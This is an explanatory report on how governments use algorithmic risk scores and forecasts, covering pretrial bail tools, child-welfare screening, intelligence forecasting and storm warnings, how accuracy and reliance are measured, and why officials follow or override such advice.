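# How governments have used algorithmic risk scores and forecasting tools, and what this shows about trust in machine advice

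## Decision aids, forecasts and how their accuracy is scored

Governments use many kinds of decision aids, which are tools that give an official a score, forecast or recommendation but leave the decision to the official. Judges in some American courts receive a score reflecting how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. When a caller reports concerns about a child, child-welfare workers see a score for the risk to that child. Intelligence agencies have collected probability forecasts from large groups of their own staff, and emergency managers use computer simulations of the atmosphere to make plans. Officials rely heavily on some of these tools and hardly at all on others, and the reasons are disputed.

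Accuracy does not fully explain why governments use some forecasts more than others. Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies funded two crowd forecasting systems. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that both often produced more accurate forecasts than traditional analysis, but that finished intelligence reports cited them about twice a year. Governors have been readier to act on weather forecasts. On 21 February 2026, *Governor Lamont Urges Connecticut Residents To Prepare for Blizzard Conditions* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) cited "various weather models" for a forecast of 16 to 22 inches of snow across the southern half of Connecticut. Lamont remarked that the forecast had changed very quickly over the previous day, but his office's next announcement, *Governor Lamont Declares State of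 Emergency Due to Major Winter Storm* (2026), barred commercial vehicles from the state's limited-access highways before the storm arrived. Rhode Island, with a forecast of 18 to 24 inches, went further and closed every road in the state to motor vehicles from 7 p.m. on 22 February, with exemptions for emergency supplies and personnel (Office of Governor Dan McKee, *Governor McKee Declares State of Emergency, Issues Travel Ban*, 2026).

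Analysts mostly declined to quote a crowd's probability in classified reports, even though doing so would seem to carry much less risk than clearing the roads before a storm. A governor who clears the roads for a storm that never comes has made an expensive and very public mistake.

### Four settings

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes home before trial, and on what conditions. In many places the judge first sees the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The PSA has a six-level score for failure to appear in court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for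 new violent crime. Its inputs are age and criminal history, not race or gender. A local table then converts the scores into a recommendation. The scoring algorithm is the same everywhere, but the table varies with local policy, law and resources (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). Researchers can check a prediction by seeing whether a released defendant returns to court and avoids new criminal activity. They can't do this for a defendant who stays in jail, a difficulty that statisticians call the selective labels problem.

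Since August 2016, child protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. The county holds hundreds of pieces of data about the people named in a report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the tool as a way to reduce them to one number, because workers struggle to use so much data systematically. The number runs from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

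Removal is an imperfect measure of harm, because a child may suffer at home without any court learning of it, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe. The county hides the score from investigators and caseworkers so that it cannot influence the later decisions that determine whether the prediction comes true. The screening decision can still affect the outcome, since a family that nobody investigates is less likely to lose a child to foster care.

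In intelligence work, an analyst decides what goes into a report and a policymaker decides what to do about it. The decision aid is a probability, such as a 60% chance that North Korea will test a nuclear weapon by a given date. In a prediction market, this probability is the price of a contract that pays out if the event happens. A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and combines their answers with an algorithm. To score such a forecast, somebody must rule on whether the event occurred. At Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, staff consult credible news reports and official data, and they may void a question whose outcome remains unclear, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. They once had to query a United Nations figure for Pakistan that was a thousand times too large.

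In weather emergencies, a governor or an emergency manager makes decisions using forecasts of snow depth, wind or flooding, usually together with a warning from the National Weather Service. Measurements show within days whether such a forecast was right. Human forecasters at the service interpret the computer models before issuing a warning, so a governor seldom acts on raw model output alone. Rhode Island's travel ban, *Executive Order 26-02* (2026), cites the service's blizzard warning as its first ground. New Jersey's governor acted on similar warnings on 25 November 2026. *Governor Sherrill Declares Statewide State of Emergency Ahead of Thanksgiving Nor'easter* (Office of Governor Mikie Sherrill, 2026) announced an order that authorised road closures and evacuations before the worst of the storm.

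The settings therefore differ in verifiability, meaning how easily people can later agree on whether a prediction was correct. Snow depth is easy to verify. A geopolitical forecast needs a carefully worded question and someone to judge the outcome. Foster-care removals are clearly recorded, but the record shows what officials did and only indirectly what happened to the child.

### Adoption, reliance and trust

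Adoption is an organisation's decision to install or pay for a tool. Reliance is how much the tool's output changes officials' decisions. Trust is the willingness to rely on the output without checking it independently, when an error would have serious consequences. Research on AI advice makes similar distinctions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, also distinguishes measures of trust from measures of reliance.

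Allegheny County adopted its family screening tool thoroughly, but some workers may have relied on it without trusting it. The county's own account, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists a competitive procurement, community engagement, validation and an ethical review, and workers have routinely generated scores ever since. An evaluation for the county, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), found that half of the call screeners surveyed were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The doubters worried that it could not take account of a family's individual circumstances, such as services that were already helping. In later interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners described feeling pressure to follow the tool, or reluctance to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

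An official can also trust a forecast without relying on it. A governor may fully believe a forecast of two inches of snow and leave the roads open, just as the governor would have done with no forecast.

An override is a decision that departs from what the tool recommends, but a score such as 14 out of 20 is not a recommendation until someone adds a rule that turns it into one. Allegheny County's rule sets the default to "investigate" when the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, and to "do not investigate" when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. With the PSA, a local table turns scores into recommendations, so two judges in different places could make the same decision about defendants with identical scores and only one of them would be overriding the tool. Differences in override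 rates between places therefore partly reflect how local officials chose to turn scores into recommendations.

### Scoring accuracy

A risk score's most basic purpose is to rank cases by risk. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended badly had a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting as half.

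Suppose a hotline receives five reports. Two of the children later enter foster care, and their scores were 18 and 9. The other three stay at home, and theirs were 14, 6 and 3. There are six ways to pair a removed child with one who stayed at home, and in five of them the removed child had the higher score. The AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores drawn at random would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The curve in the name is a graph of the share of bad outcomes caught against the share of false alarms, plotted as the cut-off for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the probability just described.)

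Ranking matters most where capacity is short. In the county studied in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams sent an investigator in only about 30% of cases, so they had to decide which families should come first. Such an agency may care more about the top of the list than about the whole ranking. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Californian comparison between a statistical model and the checklist that caseworkers were already filling in. Of the 7% of children whom the model placed at highest risk, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the checklist placed highest.

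The AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. If every probability the model produces is halved, its AUC stays the same, although the new probabilities may be badly wrong. Someone weighing the disruption of closing a highway against the chance of a blizzard needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. It is a property of a set of forecasts, and assessing it takes a long series. If one event given a 70% chance does not happen, that does not prove the forecast wrong, since even with well-calibrated forecasts about three in ten such events can be expected not to happen.

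It is also easy to make forecasts that are calibrated but useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, which originated in weather forecasting, combines both concerns in one number. It is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0:

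Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who gives 70% to ten events, seven of which occur, averages 0.21. A useful benchmark from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* is 0.25, the score of someone who always answers 50%, whatever happens.

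Squaring the error penalises exaggeration. If the same forecaster had announced 90% for all ten events to look decisive, the seven that occurred would have scored 0.01 each and the three that did not would have scored 0.81 each. The average would have been 0.25, the same as for someone who always says 50%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he or she believes.

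The three measures can rank forecasters differently. A rival forecaster in the rainy town might announce 51% before every wet day and 49% before every dry one. The rival ranks the days perfectly, with an AUC of 1, while the forecaster who always says 30% has an AUC of 0.5. But the rival's Brier score is worse, at 0.24 against 0.21, because the rival's probabilities are so far from what happened. A resident who noticed the pattern could turn the rival's forecasts into perfect ones, but one who took them at face value would do worse than with the constant 30%. A claim that a tool is "accurate" therefore needs to name the measure and give some idea of what the official will use the number for.

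Brier scores from different sources may not be comparable. Some tournaments use a two-sided version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". Good Judgment Open scores this way, on a scale from 0 to 2. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 there, compared with 0.09 on the one-sided version, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. For yes-or-no questions, halving the two-sided score gives the one-sided score. The site also averages a forecaster's daily scores over the life of a question, so forecasters do better by updating early as well as by ending up close to the truth.

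Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are, since it is easy to score well on a near-certain event such as tomorrow's sunrise. Researchers therefore prefer to compare forecasters on identical questions, or to report improvement over a benchmark. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study of the larger of the intelligence agencies' forecasting competitions, reports that the winning team beat its benchmark by about 70% on Brier scoring. That benchmark was the plain average of a group of forecasters' judgments, not a finished intelligence report.

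### Why agreement does not measure reliance

Measuring how officials use a tool is harder than scoring its accuracy. The most readily available figure, the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation, is misleading.

In the Dane County trial, a random draw determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a given case, but the researchers had the recommendation for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. The difference is about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the 75.5% figure alone would overstate how much the judge deferred to the tool.

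Much of the agreement can be explained by how often the judge and the PSA each favored a signature bond. Without the tool, the judge chose one in about 75% of cases, and the PSA recommended one in about 64%. Two people who decided at random with those frequencies would agree about 57% of the time (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36). The remaining 13 points or so presumably arise because the judge and the formula both use criminal history, which often leads to the same answer.

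Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this point into a formal definition. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[a = y(AI) | y(AI) ≠ y(H)]

In this expression, a is the final decision, y(AI) is the machine's recommendation and y(H) is the person's prior judgment. Reliance is defined only when y(AI) and y(H) differ, because if they match, the decision would look the same whether or not the person gave the advice any weight. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction when classifying experimental results.

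The Dane County counts allow a rough estimate of γ for one judge. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30.1% of cases. If seeing the recommendation only ever moved the judge towards it, then 5.6 of those 30.1 percentage points switched to agreement, which makes γ about 19%. Given the standard error, γ could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to about a third. Even a third is much less influence than the 75.5% agreement rate suggests.

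Laboratory experiments can measure γ directly by asking people for a decision before showing them the advice. Officials at work seldom record what they would have decided without the advice, so field researchers have to compare decisions made with a tool against similar decisions made without it. A randomised trial gives the cleanest comparison, but such trials came late. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County experiment, describes the experiment as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Until then, most of the debate had been about the accuracy and fairness of the scores.

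Where a trial is impossible, researchers can calculate the scores a tool would have given to cases from before its introduction, then compare the two periods. The earlier period matters because an override rate alone doesn't show whether the score changed anyone's mind. In the early years of Allegheny County's tool, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also reports that before the tool existed, workers declined to investigate one in four of the highest-risk cases. The two groups of cases may not match exactly, so the difference between these figures would prove little.

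A tool can also influence decisions in ways that agreement rates don't measure. Grimon and Mills ran a trial covering 4,681 cases in which child-protection teams could consult a risk score for a random selection of families. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, but hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams had become better at choosing which families to investigate, without following the tool's ranking more closely.

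## Four explanations of why officials follow or ignore machine advice

An official who ignores a tool's advice is making a mistake only if the tool predicts better than the official, which it often does. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical rules with professional judgment in predicting, for example, how students would perform and which parolees would violate parole. In every study, the rule did at least as well as the professionals, even though many of the rules were crude.

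*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, gives the example of a rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. The rule adds the scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracts the scores on two others and compares the result with a cut-off. It classified 70% of 861 patients correctly. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. Part of the rule's advantage is that it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a clinician who is tired or has just seen a memorable case may not.

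Formulas usually have a modest advantage over people. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well.

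Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always goes. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the formula. Researchers call a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out a "broken leg". Dawes and colleagues accepted that such facts exist, but argued that professionals who are free to make exceptions make too many.

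Some arithmetic shows why that is easy to do. If a formula answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, an official who reverses 20 of its answers at random will correct about 4 errors and spoil about 16 right answers, lowering accuracy from 80% to about 68%. Overriding improves accuracy only if the official picks cases in which the formula is more likely wrong than right, and it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. A broken leg meets that standard, but a vague sense that a defendant is different probably doesn't.

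Researchers who accept all this still disagree about why officials so often ignore machine advice and why they sometimes rely on formulas that nobody has shown to be accurate.

### The record view

The record view holds that officials come to trust a tool after they have often seen it get things right, and that they distrust it mostly because they lack such evidence. Few people who use a weather forecast could check the equations behind it, but anyone can see the next day whether it was right.

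The best-known experiments on the subject seem to count against this view. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants real data about business students or American states. The task was to predict how well each student had done, or where each state ranked for departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of data. Participants then had to stake a bonus on either the model's forecasts or a human's, which were their own in four of the five studies. In four studies, the researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's practice results, the human's, both or neither before choosing.

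People who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better forecaster. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Of the 741 participants who watched both, 610 saw the model outperform the human. Even these 610 bet on it less often than people who had never seen its results, though the gap was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues called this pattern algorithm aversion. Watching the model err lowered people's confidence in it in every study that tested this, but watching the human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one study.

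Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people with no experience of the airline model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the real figure was about 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was more accurate, yet they made worse bets. Disappointment does not fully explain this, however. Among participants who still thought the model more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast, 55% bet on it after seeing its results, compared with 63% of those who had not seen them.

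Before they see any errors, people can be quite receptive to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants for an estimate, gave them a piece of advice and let them revise. The measure was how far each person moved:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it outright. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half were told that the estimate came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, so someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved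 to 152 in the algorithm group and 149 in the other. People also gave more weight to the algorithm when forecasting pop-chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). The advice was identical in both groups, and the "algorithm" was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romance experiment, and on average the researchers predicted that people would favour human advice.

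The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier experiments who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose it more often than the human. People seem to trust an algorithm at first and lose trust when they see it make mistakes. But the preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. The participants most like the officials who receive decision aids were national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

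Later reviews found that aversion to AI varies with the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. Bail and child protection decisions do call for it, at least in the eyes of the families involved. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review of 440 results from consumer research, found a small average resistance to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and attributed much of it to context and researchers' methods.

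Seeing errors can destroy trust, but scoring might still restore it by giving officials a longer record than a few practice rounds. In the first student experiment, 29 of the 90 people who watched both forecasters did not see the model do better over their 15 students, though it was better on average. A longer record would have misled fewer of them. It would also teach officials the normal rate of error, so that a miss on a 70% forecast would not surprise them. The size of the errors seems to matter too. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein make a related claim about human experts, that their intuition becomes reliable only with practice and prompt feedback in a regular environment.

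The record view is hard to defend if officials still ignore a tool after watching it outperform them for years, or if they rely heavily on tools that have no record. *In Praise of Computation* reports that many people shift towards an algorithm once they learn something about it, but that many others do not, even in surveys.

### The incentive view

Officials are blamed for some errors but not others. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a judge releases a man who then commits a murder, the case may be on the evening news, but nobody will find out if the judge jails a man who would have done nothing wrong.

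Suppose an official faces blame M for a harm that strict action would have prevented, and blame F for strict action that proves needless. If the probability of harm is p, strict action carries less expected blame when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. That is the case when

p > F / (F + M)

If officials are blamed 19 times as much for a missed harm as for a false alarm, they will detain any defendant whose risk exceeds 5%. If the county's recommendations call for detention only above 20%, officials will override the advice and detain every defendant between 5% and 20%, even though they may believe every number the tool produces. Better predictions will change which defendants are above 5%, but officials will still use that threshold.

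A tool can also change how much blame an official faces for a decision. A judge who releases a low-scoring defendant can point to the score if things go wrong, but if the defendant had a high score, the file will show that the judge was warned. On the incentive view, officials may therefore accept a formula of unknown accuracy if it protects them from blame, and reject a highly accurate one if it creates evidence against them.

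Scored forecasts create a record of how accurate an analyst has been. An analyst who writes that a nuclear test is "possible" can hardly be wrong, but a forecast of 60% can be given a Brier score once the outcome is known. Established experts have the most reputation to lose from being scored and little to gain. Risk scores raise a similar worry. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites fieldwork in which police officers and legal professionals feared that new tools would monitor their performance and narrow their discretion. They responded by dragging their feet or by making the system's data useless.

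The incentive view implies that officials' reliance on a tool should change when the penalties change, even if the tool stays the same. For example, an agency could promote analysts for accuracy, or a legislature could protect judges who follow a recommendation. If officials did not change their behaviour after such reforms, or if those whom nobody watches used tools exactly as those under scrutiny do, fear of blame would explain little of how officials use these tools.

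### The discretion view

Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, used the term "street-level bureaucracy" for public services in which front-line workers such as police officers and social workers make policy in practice, case by case. He argued that these workers need discretion because people's situations are too varied for fixed rules. On this view, overriding a formula may be a proper use of that discretion, since the official has met the defendant or heard the caller's voice, while the formula has used only a few fields from a database.

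Defenders of discretion have two arguments, and each needs its own test. The argument from information is that officials notice decisive facts that the score leaves out. If so, then among cases with the same score, those that officials treat as more dangerous should turn out worse on average. Older psychological research gives some reason for doubt. Grove and colleagues found that professionals did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview, even though an interview is where one would expect a trained person to notice what a formula misses.

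The experiments on algorithm aversion can't settle this argument, because participants worked from the same facts as the model and had no outside information that could reveal an exception. Participants on the student task still rated the human forecaster better than the model at detecting exceptions. This shows that people can believe a human has special insight even when that is impossible, but it doesn't apply to a judge who has information the formula lacks.

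According to the argument from goals, officials depart from a tool's advice because they have goals the tool doesn't measure. A bail score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but a judge may also care about the defendant's job or a victim's fear. A judge who accepts the predicted risk and still decides against the tool's advice has not made a forecasting error. But almost any decision can look sensible if the goal is chosen afterward. To test the argument, researchers have to name the goal beforehand and check whether overrides serve it.

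Fear of blame can also lead to the same decisions as an official's goals. If M and F in the formula above stand for harm to the public instead of blame, a cautious judge with a 5% cut-off may believe that a violent crime is 19 times as bad as a needless detention. We cannot tell from override rates alone whether a judge believes this or fears bad press. A change in publicity might reveal the difference, because press coverage changes the blame for a crime but not the harm.

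Officials may want discretion partly for reasons that have little to do with facts or goals. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who knew a decisive fact would need to make a large correction, so participants who were content with a small one seem to have valued having a say.

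### The legitimacy view

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials give up their own judgment for a formula mostly when they are under attack. He described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials whom outsiders distrust need their decisions to look impersonal, and applying a rule to numbers achieves this. A confident, well-protected elite has less need for such rules because it can ask the public to accept its expertise.

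His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 a federal law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. In Porter's account, the Corps tightened and standardised its methods for calculating benefits because railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its projects and could force it to justify them, not because it sought greater accuracy. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their standing was secure, so they felt less need to bind themselves to fixed rules.

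Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, applies similar reasoning to courts. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and concludes that judges invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions when caseloads, the law and public scrutiny put conflicting pressures on them. Judges are not relying on a score if they cite it only when it supports a decision they have already made.

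The same concern for legitimacy can lead people to refuse a tool. According to research on procedural justice, which Esthappan draws on, people judge authorities by whether they listen and act respectfully and neutrally. A defendant may object to a score built on arrest records from heavily policed neighbourhoods even if it predicts well. A judge may share that objection, or may doubt that a statistical comparison with strangers is a proper reason to jail someone.

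The legitimacy view is easily confused with the incentive view, since a formula that makes a decision look fair also protects the person who made it. The two views differ on what officials will do when no one is likely to be punished. If legitimacy matters in its own right, officials should still hesitate to use a tool that no law or superior has authorised, and should accept it more readily after a fair approval process. The view is less convincing if officials use contested and uncontested tools equally, or if public objections fade as soon as the tool proves accurate.

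### Where the views part

The four views can all be partly right, but they lead to different expectations on four points.

| | Are overrides errors? | Does a better record change behaviour? | Must officials understand the tool? | Do officials trust unproven tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record view | Mostly | Yes, if officials see it often | No, results are enough | Not for long |
| Incentive view | Often for the public, seldom for the official | Only where accuracy affects blame or reward | Only enough to defend a decision | Yes, if the tool gives cover |
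| Discretion view | Often not | Only if the tool also covers what officials know and want | Yes, to see what it leaves out | Less, where officials can see the gaps |
| Legitimacy view | Accuracy alone cannot settle it | Not by itself | Someone must be able to justify it publicly | Yes, if it looks impartial and authorised |

Overrides are the hardest of these to judge, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). The effect of a change in a tool's track record is easier to study if its accuracy improves while the rules and penalties stay the same. But agencies tend to change several things at once, so when officials rely more on a new model, the reason may be the order that came with it more than its accuracy.

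The laboratory evidence leans towards the record view on whether trust requires understanding. Participants gave extra weight to an "algorithm" they knew almost nothing about. But they did not have to explain their decisions to a defendant's lawyer, and their mistakes cost them a small bonus at most. The same experiments count against a simple form of the record view for unproven tools, since participants trusted the "algorithm" label before they had seen any record.

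Officials sometimes ignore a tool for more ordinary reasons. Pruss interviewed judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that judges overwhelmingly ignored. After years of public objections, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most disputed parts. Judges no longer saw a score, only a small box that read "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else. Pruss attributes the tool's neglect to these changes, differing county customs about pre-sentence reports, and poor communication with judges, rather than to distrust of the tool. Public doubts about the tool's legitimacy had led to changes before it reached a courtroom, and those changes left judges with little to follow or override.

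## How often judges follow pretrial risk scores

Tools for pretrial release usually give judges more than Pennsylvania's sentencing tool did, providing both a score and a recommended decision. Only twelve American jurisdictions used such tools at the turn of the century. By 2022, eleven states used them statewide and 228 counties in other states had adopted them, according to figures Esthappan cites. But most judges remain free to ignore the advice and often do so.

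### From criminal record to recommendation

The PSA, the tool in the Dane County trial, uses nine facts about a defendant: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, past misdemeanor convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to jail or prison. Its developers derived the weights from about 750,000 cases (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The weights are small whole numbers, so anyone with the file could work out a score by hand.

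Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old woman for theft. She has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year. On the scale for failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2. That makes 4 points out of 7, which a conversion table turns into level 4 of 6. The scale for new criminal activity adds 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed date and 2 because she is under 23. That makes 7 points out of 13, which is level 5 of 6. She is not flagged for new violent crime, because the flag requires 4 points on a third list and she has only 2.

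The recommendation a judge receives for a defendant depends on the local table, a grid with one scale along each side and a release condition in every cell. For levels 4 and 5, one county's table might list a monthly phone call and another's electronic monitoring.

People have more room to disagree about the facts that go into the score than about the arithmetic. For instance, someone has to decide which local offences count as violent. In *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley 2024), a pretrial manager says that some counties in her state receive finished PSA scores, while others compute their own from raw records with little guidance.

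### Kentucky's default

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025), so its judges had decades to get used to the scores. In June 2011 a new law made the score a mandatory part of every bail decision and made release without posting money the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Legislators wanted to reduce a costly jail population. At the time Kentucky used its own checklist of 0 to 24 points, and about 90% of cases fell below the cut-off for high risk.

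Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, which was to release these defendants without requiring money. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the law. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without requiring money, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

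The law did change what judges ordered. Kentucky judges set bail by phone in a few minutes, after a pretrial officer described the case. Before June 2011, the officer could choose whether to mention the defendant's risk level. After that, the officer had to mention it along with the recommendation, and a judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The formula for calculating risk stayed the same.

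Albright used this to separate two effects of a recommendation. If a recommendation affects decisions only by informing judges about risk, it should not change the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level. If it also protects judges from blame, they should become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not towards high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. In about 131,000 cases, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones.

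Part of that rise could have come from judges who had not asked about risk levels before the law. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The pattern there implied that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced misdemeanor charges, although a score could have given the judge very little information about them.

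Blame can explain this even if judges' beliefs didn't change. By the earlier formula for blame, a judge with a 5% cut-off for detention would raise it to just under 10% if the legislature's recommendation halved the blame the judge would face for a release that goes wrong. Albright's finding therefore strongly supports the incentive view. It doesn't rule out the legitimacy view, since some judges may have followed the default simply because a legislature had enacted it.

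Albright found a much larger change than Stevenson and Doleac did, probably in part because the studies measured different outcomes. Albright counted the conditions that judges set at the first decision, while Stevenson and Doleac counted the defendants who got out of jail. If a judge dropped bail for a defendant who would have paid it and gone home anyway, only Albright's count would change.

The later decline in releases is harder to explain. Esthappan, citing a longer evaluation by Stevenson, links it to fading support from the court bureaucracy. That would fit the incentive view, since judges had less reason to comply once their superiors stopped pressing them. The formula did not change until mid-2013, so judges are unlikely to have lost confidence in the tool because it became less accurate, at least early in the decline.

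In an earlier version of the same paper, Albright (2024) found that a lenient recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores. Most of this gap arose because judges who heard more cases with Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This can produce a gap even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose one judge follows the recommendation 60% of the time and hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while another follows it 30% of the time and hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Together they follow it for 54% of the white defendants and 36% of the Black defendants. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less protection from political criticism.

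Kentucky has also taken some release decisions away from judges through its Administrative Release programme, which automatically releases certain people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025) found that the programme raised releases without any money condition by 50 percentage points among eligible defendants, more than tripling the earlier rate. These were the easiest cases, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if a state made every recommendation binding.

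Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the resistance to how judges keep their jobs. Kentucky's trial judges run for election, and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. Virginia adopted a sentencing tool in 2002 to divert the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The share diverted went from 34% to 33%, and the median judge diverted about 40% of those the tool recommended for diversion. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell steeply after the state introduced risk scores. The contrast fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence because New Jersey introduced the scores as part of a much broader bail reform. Some Virginia judges may also have wanted to divert more people but had nowhere to send them.

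### The same advice, different judges

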